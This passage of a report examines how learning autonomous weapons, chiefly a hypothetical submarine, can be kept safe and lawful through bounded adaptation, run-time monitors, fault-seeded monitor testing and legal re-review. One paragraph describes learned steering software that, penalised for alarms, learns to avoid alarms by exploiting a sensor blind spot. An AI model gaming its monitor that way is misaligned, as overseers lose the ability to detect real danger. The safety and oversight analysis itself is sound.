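The submarine gets no benefit from the copy's learning until engineers approve it, so this method doesn't help with a new engine that appears halfway through the patrol. It also works less well for steering, because if the copy would have turned left and the frozen model turned right, nobody finds out what the left turn would have led to. The copy needs a separate processor, or at least strict limits on its computing time, because training could otherwise delay the software that steers the submarine. An extra processor uses power and shortens endurance.

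### Letting a few settings adapt

The next step is to let a few settings change within a tested range. Suppose engineers test the sonar threshold at each whole number from 48 to 52 decibels, then let it move within that range. In the noisy strait, free learning would push the threshold to 54, but the software stops it at 52. The results below use the same spread of sounds as the earlier example.

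| Threshold in the strait | False alarms from background | Ships missed | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 50 | 25% | 0.6% | 13% |
| Learned, stopped at 52 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Learned freely, 54 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

The limited version gets most of the improvement and misses only about a third as many ships as the free one. An enemy cannot hide a ship at 53 decibels from it by playing misleading sounds, however many are played, but could still hide one at 51.

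This works only for a few settings at a time. In simulation, testers can try all 3,125 combinations of five settings with five values each, but not the roughly 95 trillion combinations of twenty such settings. Tests also have to cover the speed of change, because a steering system that is stable at each fixed setting may become unstable if the settings change too quickly. The limits don't help in conditions where every tested value is bad. If the threshold stays at its upper limit for hours, the submarine has probably met such conditions, and its software should report this at the next contact or switch to something safer.

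### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor checks what the system does, regardless of how its software works internally. A common arrangement is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers and updating them during operation. It therefore suits software that learns, but engineers must design a separate switching rule for each system.

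Suppose the submarine uses learned steering software, and engineers want to keep the vessel from hitting the seabed. They first choose a quantity to measure, here the height above the seabed, which an echo sounder reads every 2 seconds. The monitor should get this reading directly from the echo sounder, because if it relied on the steering software's estimate, one error could affect both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise favours backups that use different methods or sensors, since identical ones can fail together, as the 787's control units could.

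Engineers then calculate the threshold from the time the submarine needs to recover. In its steepest permitted dive, it sinks at 0.8 metres a second. It could sink for 2 seconds before the next reading, 1 second while control switches over, and 15 seconds while the fallback stops the dive, for a total of 14.4 metres in 18 seconds. The reading can be off by up to 2 metres, so the threshold has to be at least 16.4 metres over a flat seabed, and the engineers might choose 20. A rising seabed would need a larger margin.

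When the reading falls below 20 metres, a switch outside the steering software replaces that software's commands with the fallback's. A missing reading should trigger the switch too. The engineers also need a rule for switching back, such as staying above 40 metres for a minute. Without one, the submarine could climb to 21 metres, return control to the faulty software, and dive again.

The fallback is a simple program that levels the submarine, climbs to a fixed depth and holds its course. It must work from whatever state the submarine is in when it takes over. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) study this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. A fallback has a certified region of states from which it can recover, and the monitor must intervene before the robot leaves that region. A cautious estimate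 of the region leaves the capable controller little freedom. Their design calculates the region during operation and chooses among several fallbacks, and it stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

For some failures, the system falls back on a cruder way of doing the same job. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stops navigating by what its sensors recognise and switches to dead reckoning. The submarine could do the same if its seabed map stopped matching its depth soundings.

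A monitor cannot detect a failure that no measurement reveals. The echo sounder can show that the submarine is too low, but no instrument on board can show that the sonar model has mistaken a ferry for a warship. The monitor could check the model's confidence score, but the score can be high even when the classification is wrong. Limits on area, time and number of attacks still work when the ship is misclassified, because software can enforce them without identifying the ship.

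### Testing the monitor

Monitors typically report only whether a limit has been broken, not how likely a failure is, according to *CUBICS* (2026). To find out how much a monitor reduces risk, testers have to measure how often it catches faults. They can do this by deliberately introducing faults, such as a frozen sensor reading or a false depth sent to the steering software.

If the monitor catches 29 out of 29 seeded faults, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 90 per cent of faults of that kind. A monitor that caught exactly 90 per cent would catch all 29 only 4.7 per cent of the time (0.9^29). If it misses one, the testers need 45 detections out of 46 for the same claim. To be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent, they need 299 detections without a miss.

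A monitor that catches 90 per cent of faults would cut unhandled failures to a tenth, provided the faults seeded in testing resemble real ones and the fallback always works. The submarine's 1,000 failure-free vehicle-days support about 17 days of unsupervised operation without a monitor. The next table shows how much longer it could operate with one if either or both of those conditions fail.

| Real faults caught | Fallback works | Failures left unhandled | Limit supported |
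|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | No fallback | 100% | 17 days |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 171 days |
| 90% | 95% | 14.5% | 118 days |
| 70% | 95% | 33.5% | 51 days |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 29 days |

The 171-day figure is fragile. It combines two estimates, each made with 95 per cent confidence, which guarantees only 90 per cent confidence overall. It also holds only if the fault doesn't disable the fallback too, as a dead battery would. And if a submarine's longest trial lasted 12 days, there is no evidence of how it behaves on longer missions.

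The hardest thing to judge is how well seeded faults represent real ones. Testers tend to seed faults they have thought of, which are also the ones engineers designed the monitor to catch. Testing the monitor on twenty-nine variations of a frozen depth reading gives little evidence of whether it would catch a leak. A better sample would include faults from earlier vehicles' records and faults chosen by people who have not seen the monitor's design.

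False alarms matter too, because each one interrupts the mission, and surfacing in response could reveal the submarine. If the monitor checks once a second and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five days is about 35 per cent, assuming the checks are independent. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to stop this risk from building up. A barrier certificate is a mathematical function that shows a system will stay out of unsafe states, or will enter them only rarely. The paper's monitor gathers evidence that the certificate no longer holds, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however long it runs.

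They also connected such monitors to a preset intervention on a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Unsafe runs became less common, and the checks added 0.43 milliseconds per step. But the monitor detects evidence against the certificate rather than directly predicting danger, so it may raise the alarm too late to prevent an accident.

### The Navy's 2023 design for learning under a monitor

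The least restrictive method lets the model in control learn during the mission, with a monitor to limit the harm. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for this from a US Navy aviation centre in Lakehurst, New Jersey. The software was meant to track aircraft carrier decks by camera and keep learning as conditions changed.

One design uses several image-recognition models, each trained on different data. A manager program weighs their outputs using trust scores, such as one for how closely a new image resembles a model's training data. Another component checks whether incoming images differ from the original data. If every model's trust scores are too low, the manager program requests a new model or more training.

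Each model has a reserved set of weights and an active set that can change. The software may replace the reserved set with the active one only under three conditions:

- a human supervisor has approved the change, or somebody has switched off the approval requirement;
- the new weights meet the safety and performance standards;
- the old weights fail those standards, or they perform worse and the system is set to maximise performance.

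A run-time monitor compares the trust scores with requirements and uses a stored test set to detect whether the models have lost earlier skills. It can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

The experiments used small images of handwritten digits rather than ships' decks. The researchers trained one model on 80 digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It labelled every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent at 90 to 120 degrees. They then tested retraining by starting a system with rotations of up to 20 degrees and gradually turning the digits further.

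Retraining made no significant difference in the trials labelled "quickly changing". In those labelled "slowly changing", retraining with fast replacement of old data kept accuracy higher well beyond the original range. The monitor raised an alert for the versions that replaced data slowly or not at all. However, the digits turned by 10 degrees per step in the "quick" trials and by 5 to 20 degrees in the "slow" ones, so the results don't show clearly how much change the system could follow. The results for each set of trials are also averages of only three runs.

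Goodman and colleagues also proposed a predictor to simulate future conditions and a certifier to estimate when the system might fail. A commander would need both parts to set a time limit, but the researchers left testing them for later. They also acknowledge that the monitor cannot measure accuracy on live data, because nobody has labelled it, so the monitor uses the trust scores as a substitute. The scores were correlated with accuracy on rotated digits, but an enemy who disguised a warship would be trying to break that correlation.

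If human approval were required on the invented patrol, the submarine could change its weights only at a contact, every five days. That might give engineers time to test the change if they had enough data ashore. With the requirement switched off, no person would check the change before the submarine used it.

### What has followed

Later researchers have tried to preserve proofs of safety while a system changes. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) describes a way to retrain a network while preserving its verified properties as far as possible. This addresses forgetting more directly than testing for it afterwards, but only for properties that engineers can state and verify. For example, they could state that the submarine must not command a dive steeper than 30 degrees, but they have no comparable mathematical definition of a ferry's sound.

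Small repairs may also be quicker than retraining everything. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a method that repairs a controller's safety certificate locally when the controller meets new obstacles. The paper compares this with a shield, which intervenes when the controller is about to do something unsafe. Over 200 runs in the setting where the results differed most, local repair always succeeded and took 96 seconds, while the shield intervened 1,354 times, succeeded in 97 per cent of runs and took 573 seconds. Both methods always succeeded in ten of the twelve settings, so the advantage was mainly speed. Global retraining often failed to produce a result within two hours. The tests used benchmark problems, which are much simpler than a patrol.

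Learning can also weaken the monitor. If engineers penalise the steering software for every alarm, it may learn to avoid alarms without avoiding danger, perhaps by exploiting a blind spot in the echo sounder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which is about much more general AI systems, says that development can reduce a monitor's value in this way but that the effect will probably be minor in practice. It calls continual learning for agents built on large models a "mostly open problem".

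There is still no settled way to approve a system that keeps changing, and the FAA treats the problem as a research topic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda published in October 2026, proposes keeping the safety evidence up to date throughout a system's life, though the rules for doing this do not yet exist. Run-time monitors would record whether the original assumptions still hold.

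### The October 2026 spacecraft study

Spacecraft engineers face a similar problem, since they cannot easily recover a satellite that misbehaves. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested a neural network that told a small satellite where to point. They trained the network on the ground by reinforcement learning and did not change it in orbit. The satellite had to aim a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction while keeping it pointed at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

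Before the flight, the team ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests with the software on the spacecraft's processor, and eight that added its control hardware. In the processor tests, the team found an error in the pointing commands and found that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. In orbit, the satellite behaved much as the ground tests had suggested. The team made the closest comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position, so these comparisons do not show that the tests could have predicted the flight exactly.

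The study combines a watchdog, which estimates how well the network is performing, with a guardrail, which stops the network from breaking a limit. The guardrail can switch to a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, or change an unsafe command just enough to make it safe. For the submarine, such a change might reduce a 30-degree dive to 10 degrees without interrupting the mission.

The team trained the watchdog on simulated flights to link activity inside the network to the network's performance, then tested it on data from the real flight. The performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That would have given nearly six minutes' warning, long enough for an onboard fallback to take over. The satellite missed its target because it was correctly turning away from the Sun, so the watchdog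 predicted a loss of performance rather than a dangerous failure. One case cannot show how often the watchdog would miss problems or raise false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail's results for a later paper.

One study predicts that spacecraft will move towards learning in stages. Engineers now train models on the ground and keep them fixed after launch. Later they may keep training on the ground with new data and send regular updates, as the Navy does with its underwater drones. Training on board may eventually follow, but it would leave less opportunity to test each new version before it took control, so safety would depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails. The study covers the two stages with ground training and leaves verification of continuous learning in orbit to future work.

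## When does a change require new tests or a new legal review?

Under American rules, any change to an autonomous weapon after its main operational test requires some retesting, but senior officials must approve the weapon again only if the change is substantial. Lawyers may also have to review the weapon again, under Pentagon policy in the United States and under a treaty in many other countries. These rules suit changes that engineers make ashore and submit for approval. If a submarine alters its own target classifier (the model that labels ships "warship" or "civilian") on day 22 of a patrol, it starts using the new version before anybody can apply the rules.

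### Retesting after a change

After a weapon's first full operational test, the Department of Defense directive requires "appropriate" testing of any change to ensure that critical safety features still work as well as before. Testers must use the department's best methods, with simulation and other automated tools where feasible, and must identify any new operating states (values that reflect the system's status). A state transition matrix describes how the system can move from one state to another.

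Suppose the invented submarine has three operating states: searching for targets, attacking, and returning to port. The table is its state transition matrix.

| | To search | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From search | – | Yes | Yes |
| From attack | Yes | – | Yes |
| From return | No | No | – |

Once this submarine turns for home, it cannot attack again until somebody resets it in port.

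If engineers add a fourth state, in which the submarine lies on the seabed and listens, testers have to find out how it behaves there. If the engineers instead let the submarine defend itself on the way home, they add no state and change only one cell of the matrix, to allow a move from return to attack. But the submarine can go back to searching after an attack, so it can now resume the hunt after turning for home. Starting from a search, the old matrix allows only two different sequences of ten moves between states, and the new one allows 144. Under the directive, a changed matrix may therefore require a new operational test of the whole system.

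The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how much of this extra testing to order. The directive does not specify a number of trials or define "critical safety features".

It is unclear whether an update to the classifier creates a new operating state. If the state is just "searching", the update changes neither the state nor any cell of the yes-or-no matrix, even though an update that changes 2 per cent of the labels might make the submarine wrongly move from search to attack up to 21 times as often. If the state includes the classifier's parameters, every update creates a new state, and a submarine that learns daily could need new tests daily.

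In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) points out that a neural network's weights can shift gradually, so it is unclear when a duty to retest begins. The general duty to test any change, however, still applies on either reading of "operating state". The directive does not expressly require these tests before the changed weapon operates, but a test done after an attack cannot ensure that the safety features worked during it.

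The Pentagon also requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, under a software instruction in force since 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction concerns code that developers produce with AI tools, so it may well not cover a classifier that adjusts its own parameters at sea, which writes no code. But the reason for the rule, to prevent unchecked changes, applies just as strongly to the classifier.

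The directive also requires testers to demonstrate, before fielding, that people can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Tests of AI weapons must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Fast reprogramming is sometimes hard to reconcile with thorough retesting, and the directive gives no number of hours for either. These requirements do not permit in-field learning, because a weapon can be easy for engineers to correct without changing itself. For the submarine, even an instant correction ashore has to wait up to five days for the next contact.

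### When senior officials must review the weapon again

A modified weapon must pass both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version, and the difference puts it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

How often this happens therefore depends on how broadly the officials worded the original approval. If they approved the submarine for attacking one class of warship in the open ocean, engineers could probably retrain its classifier on better recordings of that class without a new review. Adding patrol boats to its targets would probably require one. But if the officials had approved attacks on "surface warships" generally, the approval might cover both changes. A programme manager therefore has good reason to ask for broad wording at the start, but the officials have just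 as much reason to refuse it, because it could let later changes go unreviewed.

The clause covers modified versions of a weapon, so on a literal reading it does not apply if the enemy starts using decoys but the submarine stays the same. Kwik reads it as covering operational changes too. Even on the literal reading, the new decoys would fall under a separate duty to monitor the weapon's design and environment for changes that call for more tests.

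Small updates from learning can also add up to a substantial change. If each daily update changes 0.5 per cent of the classifier's labels, 60 updates could change 30 per cent. The directive's baseline is the previously approved weapon, so officials should measure the change from the version they approved, not from the previous day's.

### Legal reviews of new and modified weapons

A weapon review is a state's examination of whether it can lawfully use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to conduct one when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. They must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state, and only a handful of states are known to conduct reviews.

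The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews all new or modified weapons under its own policy. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, an article by two US Army officers on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute, explains that American lawyers check whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering by design, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, the lawyers consider restrictions on its use and may recommend extra training or rules of engagement.

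A crew decides what an ordinary torpedo attacks, so lawyers can mostly review the torpedo by itself. The hypothetical submarine chooses its own targets, so they must also assess whether it can tell a warship from a ferry. Their review therefore covers the classifier that makes this distinction, and changing the classifier can undermine their legal opinion.

States differ on what triggers another review. Under US Army rules, the original legal opinion becomes invalid if a modification substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. Britain reviews a weapon again when its use or capability changes at all, and Australia's rules cover adaptations and modifications, according to Kwik. If the submarine's updated classifier still looks for the same warships, its intended use is the same. Whether its effects have changed substantially depends on how many more ferries it would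 hit, which nobody can know without testing it. The British wording would cover the update more easily, but British lawyers would find it just as hard to determine what had changed.

### Reviews after deployment

A 2023 legal paper on weapons that learn in the field argues that Article 36, on a plain reading, would require reviewers to predict everything such a weapon might learn before it is used. That may be impossible except for very tightly limited systems, because battlefields and enemies are unpredictable. Several scholars have therefore proposed certifying a weapon for a limited set of uses and then reviewing it periodically while it is in service.

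The paper objects that weapon reviews exist to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If lawyers look at learned behaviour only afterwards, forces may already have used the weapon in combat in a form that nobody reviewed. The paper argues that each review must therefore cover the weapon's current behaviour and anything it could reasonably learn before the next review. A series of such reviews could satisfy Article 36, but only if designers limit how much the weapon can change between them.

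On the invented patrol, the next opportunity for a review is five days away. If learning changes 0.5 per cent of the labels a day, the expected number of civilian ships mislabelled during 6 hours in the busy strait could rise from 0.2 to 5.2 by then. A lawyer who approved the submarine because of the lower figure could not honestly extend the approval to the higher one. If the submarine then misses its contact on day 25, it goes ten days without a new review, although the last one covered only five. It would have to stop learning when that review expired, and return to the approved version if later updates had gone beyond what the review covered.

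According to the paper, a weapon that learns does not need a further review if it only gets better at a fixed task and the risk of unlawful behaviour does not increase. It might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving target, for example, but not to fire closer to civilians than the original review assumed. The military lawyer William Boothby made a similar distinction in 2018. He thought it acceptable for a weapon to learn to recognise civilians more reliably, but not to loosen limits that reflect the law on targeting.

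A navy could build that line into the submarine by keeping the frozen classifier on board and allowing an attack only when both it and the learning version label a ship "warship". Learning could then only remove targets, so the submarine could not attack a civilian ship that the frozen classifier had labelled correctly. But the submarine could never learn to attack a warship that the frozen version did not recognise, and an enemy could teach it to ignore warships by playing misleading sounds. The navy might not accept this loss of military effectiveness, but it would not reduce protection for civilians. The navy would still have to watch for drift, as with any frozen model.

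Even if the law allows later reviews, they would be hard to carry out in practice. Ten submarines that learn separately become ten different weapons, each with a classifier that lawyers would have to assess. The lawyers would also need access to each new version, which a submarine can send only slowly by sound. Radio is faster, but the submarine would have to stay at the surface to use it.

### Updates needed within hours

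Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, writing for the Lieber Institute, worry more about legal reviews that arrive too late. They describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. To stay effective, an army may have to update its targeting software within hours, and the enemy may then change its disguise again. They think the war in Ukraine shows that this contest is already speeding up. One office in Washington conducts the US Army's legal reviews, and McKee and Colclough argue that it cannot keep pace.

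They suggest three possible reforms:

- letting lawyers attached to units carry out preliminary reviews, with final approval higher up;
- letting regional commands review modifications to a weapon whose basic version headquarters has approved;
- creating a faster review board at headquarters, with AI tools to sort the requests.

They also want the Army to define "substantial modification" more strictly and specify when retraining on new enemy tactics requires another review. These are the officers' own views, not Army policy.

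A Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 speeds up reviews of counter-drone systems but does not cover submarines. Lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The military services may not repeat a safety review of a system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

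A faster legal review would help the submarine if people ashore made the change. Suppose the submarine reports a new type of engine when it makes contact on day 25, and engineers take three days to retrain and test the classifier. If the legal review takes another 10 days, the new version would not be ready for the contacts on days 30 and 35, and the submarine would receive it on day 40. If a regional lawyer finished the review in one day, the submarine could receive it on day 30.

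But faster legal review does not produce more test evidence, and a few dozen recordings of the new engine support only a weak claim about the classifier. Urgency is also a weaker argument for speeding up review for a submarine that can receive updates only every five days than for a drone unit that can load one each evening. If the submarine changes its own classifier between contacts, none of the three reforms lets a lawyer review the change before it takes effect.

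### When only the knowledge has changed

Most rules on repeated reviews apply to factual changes, such as new software or a new environment. Kwik argues that they leave out an important kind of change, the discovery that a weapon has always had a dangerous flaw, which he calls an epistemic transformation.

In his hypothetical example, drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because patterns on the local clothing, seen from a certain angle, confuse the target-recognition model. The model has not changed since it passed its tests, so freezing it would not have prevented the deaths, and most re-review rules would not apply. Each platoon might dismiss its own case as an accident. Only someone who compared reports from several platoons would notice that the cases were related.

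The Patriot battery at Dhahran is a partial example. The timing fault had been in the software all along, but the Army later received data showing it. A rule requiring officials to reassess the weapon when such evidence arrived might have led them to calculate a safe running time. Belgium has a rule that could work this way, under which a weapon goes back to its reviewers if relevant new information appears after they have finished, although Kwik cites it as a rule for the development stage.

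Under Kwik's proposal, iterative assessment, legal reviewers would treat every approval as provisional, collect data from operations, and revise the approval when they learn something new. Commanders would meanwhile watch for harm to civilians, share reports with other units, and act without waiting for the slower legal process. In the drone example, lawyers might eventually bar the drones from regions where people wear such clothing, but Kwik expects this to take longer than the month in which the deaths occurred.

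He presents this as best practice, not as something the law already requires, and accepts that a duty to keep reviewing weapons after adoption is hard to find in the text of Article 36. Continued reviews would also be expensive, and existing practice is not encouraging. Research he cites by Hathaway and Khan found that American assessments after attacks often rely on incomplete data and focus mainly on whether the attack achieved its military purpose.

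The weakness with submarines is that their reports arrive late. If ten submarines share a flaw and all report on the same day, each could attack a ferry before anyone ashore knows there is a problem. If the navy staggers their reports evenly, it hears from one every 12 hours. It could then broadcast a short low-frequency signal telling the others to hold fire, provided they are listening at the right depth. Someone also has to recognise the mistake in the first submarine's records, which may list the target only as a "warship". Kwik suggests that AI weapons should record every input and output. An analyst ashore with the original sound recording would have a chance of noticing that the label was wrong.

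In-field learning makes this harder, because a lesson from one submarine may not apply to another that has learned something different. Kwik repeats a warning that online learning could invalidate a legal review as soon as the weapon is in use. He thinks this concern is often overstated, because adjusting individual weights does not fundamentally change how a model behaves. That is reasonable for a single small update, but only tests can show whether it is still true after many updates over a patrol.

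### Approving future changes in advance

American medical device regulators have tried another approach, approving a plan of changes before the manufacturer makes them. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accept a "predetermined change control plan", and the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The plan can also cover changes the software makes automatically.

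For example, a company that sells software for detecting irregular heartbeats could plan to retrain it for new brands of sensor. The plan might require each new version to detect at least 95 per cent of the cases in a test set that the developers have never seen. If a version scored 93 per cent, the company would keep selling the old one.

A navy could write a similar plan for the submarine. The plan might let the sonar threshold move between 48 and 52 decibels, a range testers had already covered. It might also let the classifier learn, as long as each new version gave the same labels as the approved one on 750 stored recordings. If all the labels matched, the navy could be 95 per cent confident that the two versions disagree on no more than about 0.4 per cent of such sounds. If even one label differed, the submarine would go back to the approved version.

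This fits the 2023 paper's condition fairly well, because lawyers would know in advance how far the weapon could change between reviews. It might also fit the directive, because a change inside the plan would arguably stay within what the senior officials approved, and the directive favours automated testing. But the head of the test office would still have to accept a test that the submarine runs on itself, with nobody checking the result.

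The comparison fails mainly because the submarine's mistakes are harder to discover. A hospital can check the software's answers against a specialist's diagnosis, and a manufacturer that finds a bad update can warn its customers and withdraw it. The submarine has no confirmed answers to check against at sea. Testing it on stored recordings can show that it still handles old sounds the same way, but not that it has learned the right thing about new ones.

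Unlike patients, enemies also try to defeat the software. An enemy who learned the limits in the submarine's plan could exploit them, for instance by hiding a ship just below the highest permitted threshold. Keeping the plan secret would help, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the limits were sensible. The FDA is independent of the companies whose plans it approves, while the Pentagon itself buys, tests and legally reviews its weapons.

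The approach therefore suits steering better than targeting, as is true of in-field learning in general. A plan for an armed submarine out of contact could reasonably include small steering adjustments and changes that only make it hold fire more often. If the submarine meets a type of warship that its frozen classifier does not recognise, it could record the sound and leave the decision to people ashore.
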